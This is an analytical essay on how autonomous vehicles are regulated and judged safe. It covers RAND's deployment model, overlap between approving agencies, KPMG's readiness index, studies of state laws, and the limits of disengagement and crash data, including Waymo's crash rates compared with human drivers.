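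RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article about the work, describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, buyers wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars and then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years and saving 580,000 lives.

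Kalra and Groves's argument depends largely on the assumption that the cars improve mostly by driving. If they do, a country that keeps them off the road also keeps them from getting better. Waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, but better simulation would make it more plausible. A company that learns in Phoenix can send the improved software to Boston, so a single city's refusal slows learning much less than a national ban.

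The other assumption is that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer on the day they go on sale. Koopman and Wagner object to this. By Kalra's own earlier formula, confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate, with the same confidence and the same 80% chance of detecting it, would take about 51 billion miles. A government cannot apply a 10% threshold it cannot measure. The car it admits might be 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, and the early years of the model would look quite different in the second case. Kalra acknowledged in the article that no accepted method existed for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety.

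The model is also a poor argument against most actual test rules, because it estimates the harm from waiting 20 years for nearly perfect cars. Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for ten hours a day would cover California's 100,000 miles in 40 days, though encountering every condition in the ODD could take a year because weather varies by season. New York's rule is closer to what Kalra and Groves had in mind, since it requires a licensed driver no matter how much evidence there is.

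Kalra said the right safety threshold for deployment probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband co-founded the delivery company Nuro, and stated that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### Averages and the people behind them

Total deaths may fall while deaths rise in a group that never chose to ride in a robotaxi. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of fewer deaths overall but more among cyclists. Koopman and Widen quote a starker example, in which a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians saves 900 lives and may still be unacceptable. They apply the same reasoning across time. If a government tolerates extra danger now because it expects the software to improve, today's road users bear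 a risk for the benefit of future ones. Kalra and Groves make an ethical choice when they let a life saved in 2065 offset a death in 2025 in their totals.

Koopman and Widen also doubt that past averages predict the future of a fleet whose vehicles all run the same driving software. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of one another, but a faulty update or a power cut can affect hundreds of robotaxis in the same hour. A company with an excellent record may therefore still have many failures at once. This is a good argument for capping a company's fleet size, as Nevada does, even when its record is clean.

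Some harms, such as delays to fire engines, don't appear in crash statistics. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that 11 of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. This is at most weak evidence that such harms fall disproportionately on poor districts, because the Tenderloin also has some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency crews, which gives robotaxis more chances to obstruct them.

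Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), would replace the single average with a list of minimum conditions. A fleet would have to be no more dangerous than human drivers overall, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, obey the rules of the road and avoid the kind of conduct for which people lose their licences. A company could not make up for failing one condition by excelling at another. Koopman sees no reason to hold back a fleet that meets them all until it is perfect.

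But the proposal makes the statistical problem worse. Pedestrians account for fewer than one in five American road deaths, by Koopman's figures, so showing that a fleet is no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are takes roughly five times as many miles as showing the same for everyone. Koopman wrote that no company yet had enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths of any kind. A regulator would therefore have to judge most of these conditions from near misses, traffic violations and complaints, and decide how much of each to tolerate.

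### Two agencies and one applicant

KPMG's preference for a single agency reflects a common view that duplication in government is waste. The political scientist Martin Landau attacked that view in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. He argued that an organization stripped to the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces the passage.

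Requiring approval from two agencies can keep out more unsafe companies, but it can also turn away more safe ones. Suppose a vehicle agency and a passenger agency each review every applicant, and each wrongly passes 10% of unsafe companies and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe company has a 1% chance of getting both approvals (0.1 × 0.1). A safe company has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9), so the two agencies together refuse 19% of safe companies.

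| Arrangement | Unsafe companies approved | Safe companies refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent agencies, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two independent agencies, either may approve | 19% | 1% |
| Two agencies that read the same company file in the same way | 10% | 10% |

Whether approving only 1% of unsafe companies is worth refusing 19% of safe ones depends on how many applicants are unsafe. Among 100 applicants of whom 20 are unsafe, adding the passenger agency stops about two more unsafe companies and turns away about seven more safe ones. If half the applicants were unsafe, it would stop one more unsafe company for each additional safe one it turned away. Each extra veto also increases the share of safe companies refused. If each of Greater Manchester's ten councils independently refused 10% of safe applicants, a safe company would have only a 35% chance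 of winning all ten consents.

A second agency's approval adds no information if both agencies make the same mistakes. Each may rely on crash reports, a safety case and test results that the company wrote. If the company leaves a dangerous fault out of these documents, the vehicle agency and the passenger agency will both miss it. Regulators faced this problem when Cruise gave several of them an incomplete account of a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

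Partial dependence does nearly as much damage. If half of each agency's wrong approvals come from a misleading file that would fool any reader, and the other half from independent slips, the two agencies together approve 5.3% of unsafe companies, rather than the 1% they would approve if all their errors were independent. A third agency would lower that only to about 5%. The same limit applies to machinery. According to NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, redundancy cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of an event that disables every backup at once.

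The value of a second agency therefore depends on where it gets its evidence. Singapore's authority watches the car drive on a closed circuit, Chinese cities require a report from a third-party testing body, and San Francisco's firefighters keep their own record of robotaxis that got in their way. A single agency that used all three kinds of evidence might well catch more problems than two agencies reading the same company file.

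The calculation also assumes that adding a second agency does not change how hard the first one works. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier research for treating agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which agencies choose their own effort and may disagree with the politicians who appointed them. If each agency checked less carefully because the other was also checking, and therefore approved 32% of unsafe companies, both would approve about 10% of them, which is no better than one careful agency.

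Agencies that decide in sequence can cause another problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Optimal Regulatory Design, Fragmentation, and Abolition* discusses a model by Klick, Parisi and Schulz in which one body's approval increases what the next can extract. The post concerns mergers, but a robotaxi company is in much the same position. Once the company has spent months and millions on a road permit, an agency that controls fares can demand large concessions before the company would give up on the service.

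### Overlaps and gaps

*Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen, treats the division of power as a tool for legislators. They can give two agencies authority over the same matter, so that each has a reason to build expertise and compete, or they can leave part of a matter to no agency. Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014) names two arrangements in financial regulation. Under "either-or enforcement", either agency can enforce the law, while under "mother-may-I", one agency needs another's permission. Britain's new passenger permits, with their local vetoes, work like mother-may-I, while the separate powers of California's two agencies to stop a paid service are closer to either-or.

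William Buzbee's *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) argues, by contrast, that when several bodies could deal with a problem and none clearly must, each has good reason to leave it alone. The one that acts bears the full burden, may intrude on the others' authority and has to share the credit, while a citizen with a complaint does not know whom to blame. The incentives resemble those that lead herders to overgraze a common, but here they produce too little regulation.

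A robotaxi stalled in front of a fire station fits Buzbee's description, because three state and federal agencies have authority over the problem but none has sole responsibility for it. NHTSA could treat it as a vehicle defect, the DMV as a breach of permit conditions, and the utilities commission as a failure of service. The city, which suffers the delay, has the least power over the permit.

Landau and Buzbee seem to disagree about whether more agencies catch more problems because they are describing different situations. In the calculation above, the law requires both agencies to decide on every applicant, while Buzbee's agencies can choose whether to act. Dividing authority is therefore likely to work better for permits, which someone must sign, than for problems that appear after the car is on the road.

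### Coordination and the robotics commission

The average US federal law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that the practice of dividing authority is too entrenched for mergers to eliminate, and that consolidating agencies would not remove the underlying conflicts. A single agency that must both promote and police robotaxis, as Singapore's does, still has to manage the conflict between those goals.

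Freeman and Rossi (2012) prefer to make the existing agencies work together. Their report for a federal advisory body, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*, lists ways to do this, including duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, and joint policymaking. For robotaxis, that could mean a single incident report that goes to NHTSA, the DMV and the utilities commission at once, with an agreement on which agency replies and within how many days.

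Coordination also has drawbacks. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that when a statute compels agencies to cooperate, it can become unclear who is accountable to the president. Coordination also conflicts with Landau's argument, because agencies that share their conclusions start to share their mistakes, and the 1% in the table rises back towards 10%. Sharing raw incident data while keeping the judgements separate would avoid much of this problem. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that overlap and coordination are separate dimensions, and that reformers run a risk when they confuse them. Two agencies may meet every week or never speak, whether or not their powers overlap. KPMG's mark for a single agency measures neither overlap nor coordination.

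In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), a paper for the Brookings Institution, the legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a new body with a small permanent staff of engineers and lawyers. It would advise other agencies, legislators and courts, fund research and bring interested parties together. Calo argued that agencies were handling driverless cars, drones and surgical robots separately, although the machines raised related questions and few officials understood them. When Toyota cars appeared to accelerate by themselves, for example, the transport department had to ask NASA engineers to help examine the electronics.

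Calo's proposed commission would not have issued permits or written binding rules, at least at first, so it is a weak precedent for giving one agency sole charge of self-driving cars. NHTSA would have kept authority over vehicles and the states authority over roads, with better advice on both. Britain's coordinating office, CCAV, does similar work, but only for vehicles. NHTSA's Office of Automation Safety now meets part of the need that Calo identified. His argument remains stronger for state motor-vehicle departments, which must judge safety cases with far fewer engineers, and for questions common to many kinds of machines, such as how many robots one remote worker can safely supervise.

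An adviser could also reduce the number of independent opinions. If every agency relied on the same commission to assess a company's software, an error by the commission would affect them all.

### What each argument predicts

Several of these claims have consequences that somebody could look for.

| Argument | What should follow if it is right | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Early deployment speeds up learning | Crash rates fall faster in fleets that cover more miles | Crashes and mileage by company and software version |
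| Mileage minimums screen out poor systems | Companies that complete them have fewer failures in their first driverless months | Early incidents in California and Texas |
| Averages conceal shifts in risk | Total injuries fall while those of one group rise | Injuries by type of road user, with a human baseline for each |
| A second agency catches errors | It stops or restricts companies that another agency approved, for faults that later prove real | Refusals, suspensions and their reasons |
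| Shared data cancel the benefit | Agencies with their own tests or records find faults that the others miss | Who first detected each fault, and from what source |
| Nobody acts when several bodies could | Problems without a clear owner wait longer for a formal response | Dates of the earliest complaint and order |
| Coordination works without merger | Conflicts and delays fall after agencies sign an agreement | Decision times before and after |

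Calo's proposal is harder to test because no federal robotics commission exists. Researchers could compare agencies before and after they added specialist staff, but those agencies usually gained new powers and larger budgets at about the same time.

Comparing places is an unreliable way to check the claims about test limits, because companies use the same software in different places. If loose rules in Texas help a company improve its software, its cars in California improve too, and a comparison of the two states would show no benefit from the Texas rules. Tracking one company's software through successive versions would be more informative. The test of mileage minimums has a similar flaw, because a company may have already driven a million miles in California before it enters Texas.

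The evidence needed to judge divided authority is incomplete, because crashes eventually reveal that an agency approved an unsafe company, but no driving record exists to show that it refused a safe one. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to refuse too often, and a researcher who counts only crashes will tend to conclude that the refusals were right.

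## Country rankings and statistical comparisons of laws

KPMG's *Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2018) gave countries marks for having few limits on testing, publicly funded pilots and a single agency in charge. KPMG assumed that these policies speed up self-driving cars, so the rankings are not evidence that they do. It did not check whether countries with few limits got more testing, safer cars or earlier services.

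### How the 2018 scores worked

KPMG compared 20 countries on 26 measures in four groups: policy and legislation, technology and innovation, infrastructure, and consumer acceptance. Twenty measures came from existing data. KPMG and a research firm, Roubini ThoughtLab, scored the other six from media reports, press releases and other public documents.

Four of those six belong to the policy group, and each has a maximum of seven marks:

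- Test rules: more marks for supportive regulations and few restrictions on when, where and how companies may test.
- Pilots: more marks for more government-funded trials.
- Agency: low marks for spreading responsibility over many bodies, middling marks for giving it to an existing agency, and the highest marks for a specialized body with sole responsibility.
- Investment: more marks for government spending on infrastructure for self-driving vehicles.

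The other three measures in the policy group rate government in general. Government capability comes from another KPMG index, and the World Economic Forum supplied ratings of how effective lawmakers are and how well the legal system lets companies challenge regulations.

These measures use different units, so KPMG converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 by the "min-max" method:

converted score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

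On government capability, for example, Brazil had the lowest value (0.451) and Singapore the highest (0.841). The United States had 0.657, which converts to 0.53. KPMG then averaged the seven policy measures with equal weights and gave the four groups equal weight in the total, so each policy measure makes up 1/28 of the final score. The published figures imply a maximum of 9 points per group and 36 overall, so one extra mark for test rules added about 0.18 points to the total.

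| Country | Test rules (of 7) | Pilots (of 7) | Agency (of 7) | Investment (of 7) | Policy score (of 9) | Policy rank | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8.49 | 1 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 7 | 7.89 | 3 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.55 | 4 | 5 |
| United States | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.38 | 10 | 3 |
| China | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.38 | 16 | 16 |
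| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 18 | 20 |

Only three countries got a higher mark from KPMG for test rules than the United States, so its policy rank of 10th does not mean that KPMG thought its rules were strict. If the United States had got full marks for rules, pilots and agency, it would have gained 0.64 points, risen to 8th on policy and stayed third overall. South Korea is an even clearer example of how much the general ratings matter. Its four marks add up to 26 out of 28, the same as Singapore's, but it came 14th on policy because the World Economic Forum rated its lawmakers and legal system poorly.

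Electric cars contributed more to the Netherlands' score than its test rules did. The density of charging stations counted for 1/24 of the total, slightly more than test restrictions. Charging density and the market share of electric cars together gave the Netherlands about 2.3 points more than Singapore. Its overall lead was 1.65 points, so Singapore would have come first without those two measures.

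The min-max method also makes every score depend on which countries are in the sample. KPMG left out Norway, where electric cars had a share of nearly 29%, compared with 6.4% in the Netherlands. Including Norway would have cut the Dutch score on that measure from 1 to 0.22.

### Marks that don't fit the criteria

KPMG published no rule for distinguishing a 5 from a 6, and some scores are hard to reconcile with its stated criteria. Singapore got 7 for test rules, although it banned trials without official authorization and, according to KPMG, required a qualified safety driver. Britain got 6, although KPMG said it allowed driverless cars on any public road without a permit. Mexico got 1 because it had "no apparent regulations" on testing. KPMG seems to have rewarded governments for passing laws to encourage testing rather than for having few restrictions.

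The pilot scores have similar problems. Canada got the maximum for government-funded pilots, but the main evidence in its profile is that Ontario had issued seven testing permits, which are not funding. Germany and Austria each got 6 for pilots, yet in the consumer acceptance group both got zero for people living near tests, because an atlas of city trials listed none there. The atlas may have missed motorway projects such as Germany's A9 test bed, but a reader can't tell which trials the scorers counted.

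India's four zeros are largely due to its transport minister's statement in July 2017 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take people's jobs. The statement is a fair reason for a zero on test rules, but it is weak evidence of which department would handle the subject.

A single score per country also leaves out differences within the country. The United States' score of 6 applies both to New York, which then required a police escort for every test, and to Texas, which had just barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles.

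### The later editions

The second edition of KPMG's Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index, published in 2019, ranked 25 countries and again put the Netherlands first. The third and apparently last edition, the *2020 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2020), covers 30 countries and jurisdictions and puts Singapore first, followed by the Netherlands, Norway and the United States.

The 2020 policy group kept the measures of test rules, pilots and agencies, each still worth 1/28, but no longer included government investment. A rating of how "future-oriented" a government is had replaced the one on lawmakers, and data sharing was a new measure.

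These changes raised the United States' policy rank from 10th to 6th, even though its marks for test rules, pilots and agency were the same as in 2018. The whole improvement came from the general ratings, partly because business executives rated the American government higher for being future-oriented than they had rated its lawmakers for being effective. The rise was therefore not a sign of looser rules or better coordination.

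China's policy rank, by contrast, fell from 16th to 21st, even though its mark for test rules rose from 4 to 5.5 and its mark for pilots rose from 4 to 6.5, level with the United States. It fell only because more countries were ranked. Among the 20 countries in the first edition, China moved up one place, to 15th, despite scoring zero on the new data-sharing measure.

Hungary and Singapore shared the highest mark for their agencies in 2020, but Hungary ranked only 25th on policy. A government that fully followed KPMG's advice on agencies could gain at most 1.3 points out of 36.

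### The ranking and the services of 2026

By late 2026 companies were running driverless taxis in cities in the United States and China, which KPMG had ranked 10th and 16th on policy. Singapore, ranked first, had chosen operators for shuttles in one residential district, and the shuttles were to start with safety staff on board. Croatia does not appear in any edition of KPMG's ranking, though the local company Verne launched a commercial robotaxi service there in April 2026 with Uber as a partner.

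This looks bad for the index but doesn't refute it. Companies go where they can spread the cost of their software over many rides, and a single American state or Chinese province can offer more rides than all of Singapore. Good rules might have increased testing in Singapore and still left it far behind.

Companies also tend to start near home. In 2018, KPMG counted 163 self-driving technology companies headquartered in the United States and none in Singapore. It then divided by population, which put Sweden, with about five companies, slightly ahead of the United States. China had about a dozen and scored close to zero. A robotaxi industry needs only a few strong companies and one city to start in, so dividing by population is less suitable here than for a question about the average citizen. The population adjustment is probably one reason KPMG underrated China on technology (15th) as well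 as on policy.

*Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), a survey of national rules, reported that testing in China remained slow because the country had yet to revise its laws. China's laws have also changed since then. The country has issued national testing rules, and several of its cities have allowed cars with nobody inside. China's low mark in 2018 may therefore have been accurate, and its later progress might even support KPMG's view that permissive rules help. But that progress might equally show that a government with ambitious domestic companies rewrites its rules to suit them.

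KPMG did not say what a high score predicts, or by when, which makes the index harder to test. Its clearest forecast was that the bottom four countries, India, Mexico, Russia and Brazil, might adopt the technology more slowly. That is a weak test of the policy scores, because all four also scored badly on technology and infrastructure, and KPMG noted that its ranking correlated highly with economic development. With 20 countries and 26 measures, no statistical method could separate the effect of testing rules for self-driving vehicles from the effect of everything else rich countries have in common.

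### What spreads the laws

American states make a better sample than countries, since they share a currency, federal vehicle standards and many of the same companies. Most of the research on them, however, is about why states pass permissive laws and does not address the effects of those laws.

Political scientists call the spread of a law from one government to another "policy diffusion". A state may copy a law because it worked elsewhere (learning) or because it fears losing business to a neighbour (competition). *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) looked for both, using interviews and a "dyadic" analysis, which examines pairs of states for signs that one follows the other. It found substantial evidence of learning between states, helped by intergovernmental organizations and companies. Pairing makes the data look richer than they are, because 50 states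 form 2,450 ordered pairs but have only 50 legislatures. If companies carry the lessons between states, learning is also hard to tell apart from lobbying.

Alnajjar, Ozbay and Iftekhar (2023) followed 29 urban areas in 23 states from 2011 to 2018, for at most 232 yearly observations. Their fixed-effects logistic regression estimated how the odds of having a law shifted as an area's own characteristics changed over time, controlling for permanent differences between areas, such as climate. The odds of allowing tests rose with electric-car use, economic output per person, freeway traffic and a land-use score, and fell as road deaths increased.

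States write these laws, so areas in the same state do not provide independent evidence, and 23 states can supply only a few legal changes. Electric-car use and output per head also rose across most of the country as the laws spread, so a model that doesn't remove the national trend will link these increases to the laws even if neither affects the other.

*Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024), by researchers at North Dakota State University, examined which of the 48 contiguous states made a human backup driver optional. The researchers began with 55 facts about each state and cut them to 19 by removing totals and near-duplicates. They trained ten types of model. The best was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

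States were more likely to make the driver optional if they had:

- fewer people per square mile
- less port traffic per head
- fewer Democratic electoral votes per million people
- more road deaths per head
- more people for each public transport agency

Even the best model predicted poorly, which is unsurprising given 19 predictors and only 48 states. The researchers acknowledge the low scores, present the list as a source of hypotheses, and warn against interpreting it as cause and effect.

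The results also need caution because the model compares "optional" states with all others, a group that mixes states that require a driver, states where a bill to require one failed, and states with no clear rule. In addition, every predictor dates from 2021, but some of the laws are older. Texas, for example, passed its law in 2017, so its road deaths in 2021 cannot have influenced that vote.

The two studies also differ on road deaths, which are associated with more permissive laws in one and less permissive laws in the other. Both results could be correct, since Alnajjar and her co-authors followed changes within cities and looked at whether a state allowed testing at all, while the North Dakota team compared states at a single point in time and looked at rules about the driver. Together, the studies don't establish whether dangerous roads make states more welcoming to self-driving vehicles.

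The North Dakota team found no significant association between a state's political leaning and its rule on backup drivers, and concluded that the issue was bipartisan. Yet the number of Democratic electoral votes per million people was one of the model's most useful predictors. This may be partly because every state has at least three electoral votes, so the measure is high in small Democratic states and reflects population as well as party.

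*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, which uses data on more than 700 state policies over seven decades, found that until 2000 the best predictor of what a state would adopt was what nearby states had adopted, and that political alignment has been a better predictor since. Laws on self-driving cars may be an exception, or 48 states may be too few to show the pattern.

### Whether looser laws bring more testing

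Comparing the strictness of each state's rules with its number of testing companies is a poor way to tell whether strict rules attract companies. California has had some of the most detailed rules in the country, and The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021) counted more than 50 companies with permits to test there. It is more likely that the companies, their engineers and their investors were already in California, and that the state wrote detailed rules because it had so much testing to regulate.

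Testing also came first in Pittsburgh. The Regulatory Review reports that the city had already spent years accommodating test cars near Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute when companies began looking for a commercial proving ground. William Peduto, then the mayor, said companies wanted clear rules and experienced local officials. If he was right, the earlier testing partly created the conditions that attracted them.

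Governments may also loosen rules because they expect an industry to arrive. *Governing autonomous vehicles* traces Britain's relaxed approach to a plan for a national testing cluster that would attract foreign investment. Pennsylvania, which in 2021 asked companies for little beyond a safety self-assessment that most had already written, was competing with other states for the industry's jobs. In both cases, ambition to host the industry could have led to both the loose rules and the testing, in which case a correlation between the two would exaggerate the effect of the rules.

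Choosing which states to study can introduce the same error. Ahsan and colleagues selected ten jurisdictions partly for their documented testing or deployment, then sorted them into three tiers of regulation. That selection suited their purpose of describing how permission works, but their sample can't be used to find out whether law attracts testing, because states that passed a permissive law and got no test cars are less likely to be in it.

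Researchers also disagree about what the laws are. *The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, uses a legislative database covering 2010 to 2023 to record which states had laws on six subjects: commercial use, insurance, licensing, operators, testing and privacy. California had all six and ten states had none. North Dakota had three, but the machine-learning study lists it among the four states without legislation. The table also doesn't distinguish laws that grant favours from laws that impose burdens, so adding up its ticks would treat them as the same. Under commercial use, Alabama's tick is for an exemption that lets trucks drive close together in research convoys, while Connecticut's is for an official's power to enter private property to correct unsafe conditions.

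The effects of these laws are as hard to measure as the laws themselves. Researchers can count test miles in California because the state requires companies to report them. Georgia and Wyoming have no such requirement, so the places with the lightest rules also have the least data on what happened under them.

Mallinson and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that differences among state rules could either discourage or attract investment. Differing rules raise a company's costs, since it must learn and comply with each set, and investors have worried that self-driving companies will struggle to expand across state lines. But a company can also start in the friendliest state and then press others to follow, which may attract investment. The article does not estimate either effect for self-driving cars and proposes the question for future research.

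None of these studies estimates how limits on place, time or manner affect testing, investment or crashes, and there may be no study that does so. *State Laws for Autonomous Vehicle Safety, Equity, and Insurance* (Ehsani, Vernick and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the laws of thirty states and concluded that researchers still lack the data needed to evaluate their effectiveness.

A better design would compare states that changed their laws with similar states that didn't, both before and after the change. Suppose one state loosens its rules and its test fleet grows from 100 cars to 300, while the fleet in a similar state with unchanged rules grows from 100 to 250. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 200 additional cars in the first state to the new rules. The growth in the second state suggests that 150 of them would have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the new rules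 is 50 cars. That estimate is still too high if the first state changed its law because a company had already promised to come.

Recent changes could be used in such a study. California opened its permits to heavy driverless trucks in April 2026. Texas began requiring authorization for driverless vehicles in late May 2026, under a law that had taken effect the previous September. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025) counted 67 bills in 25 states that year, with new laws in Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia. Montana could be the most useful of these because it had no law on any of the six subjects in Mallinson and colleagues' table, which gives a clean baseline. But it is sparsely populated, and few robotaxi companies would go there under any rules.

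The small number of companies may be the hardest problem. If Waymo alone enters or leaves a state, that state's figures can double or collapse for reasons unrelated to its law. Even data on all fifty states would then reflect the plans of a few firms.

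## Crash data from permitted fleets and tests on closed tracks

The few companies that dominate each state's figures must report their crashes, and Waymo also publishes how far its driverless cars travel. Researchers can use both numbers to estimate whether a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, but determining whether the law affected the result is much harder.

### Why disengagement rates mislead

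California's disengagement reports, which the state dropped in 2026, listed system failures and takeovers by test drivers. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV (2026). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used that year's reports to criticize Nuro, whose disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025. Nuro drove 157,561 miles in 2025, or about 650 miles per disengagement.

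That average depends on the roads and the drivers' instructions as well as the software. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, which they do every 500 miles. The other tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car is wrong, so they take over every 5,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better, partly because its drivers take more risk.

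California never defined its disengagement reporting requirement precisely enough for companies to report uniformly, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024). Companies also stopped reporting disengagements once they moved from testing to deployment, so the figures left out the most mature services.

A DMV spokesman said in 2020 that the disengagement reports were never meant "to compare one company with another" (Claims Journal, 2020). Cruise also dismissed miles per disengagement as a measure, although its own figure had just risen 134% in a year. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules explains that the agency dropped the reports because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies had lobbied for the replacement measure, which covers only malfunctions.

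The narrower measure may miss takeovers that prevented crashes. Chen and Shladover cite earlier research in which 68% of disengagements occurred when a collision would otherwise have been imminent.

### What counts as a crash

Company policy influences crash reports less, but they depend heavily on how a crash is defined. *Reporting Collisions*, California's older testing rule in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report any collision that injured someone or damaged property within ten days.

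The main national source of crash data is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. For automated driving systems (ADS), it covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the latest amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report other crashes that damaged property the following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car hit the other vehicle.

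A light bump from behind while a robotaxi waits at a red light therefore no longer appears in the data. A fleet that had ten such bumps a month would appear to have ten fewer crashes a month from June 2025, even if its driving had not changed.

The order does not require companies to report mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA described the order as an early warning of defects and declined to add mileage because that would change the order's focus and burden companies. NHTSA's public data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it runs more cars for more miles. But NHTSA's planned rule to make the order permanent could require fleet numbers and miles travelled, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

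*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures several other ways the federal files can mislead researchers. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage, so a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash. Companies also use different terms for driverless operation. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search of the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

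### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
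|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals were computed from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own rates. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

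The first row counts crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, was reportedly injured. The last row counts only crashes in which a police report records that someone was killed or incapacitated. Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, so the count of three could rise. The last row also combines deaths with serious injuries. These figures don't settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, even though the company's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

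The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer with no other road user involved, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up 88 of the 183.

Waymo employees did this work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper also by company employees, applied the same methods to 56.7 million miles of driving. Waymo lets anyone download the mileage and the list of crashes.

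### A benchmark from the same streets

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

These adjustments matter because human crash rates differ between places. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet that drove only in Phoenix, exactly as well as the local humans, would appear 71% safer than people if it were compared with San Francisco's drivers.

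Permit limits can lead to the same error. If a state confines a fleet to slow streets during the day in dry weather, the fair comparison is with humans driving on those streets under the same conditions. Comparing the fleet with all local driving would credit the software with safety that came from the easier conditions.

Waymo adjusts its comparison with human drivers for place but not for time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the comparison would understate the safety of a service that does an unusually large share of its driving then. It would overstate the safety of a service that pauses during storms, because the human figures include crashes in those storms.

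Two other features of the comparison increase Waymo's apparent advantage. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Robotaxis also often crash with nobody inside to injure. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 44% of those with a passenger on board injured someone, compared with 14% of those without. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries at the rate for occupied cars, the reduction would be roughly 72%.

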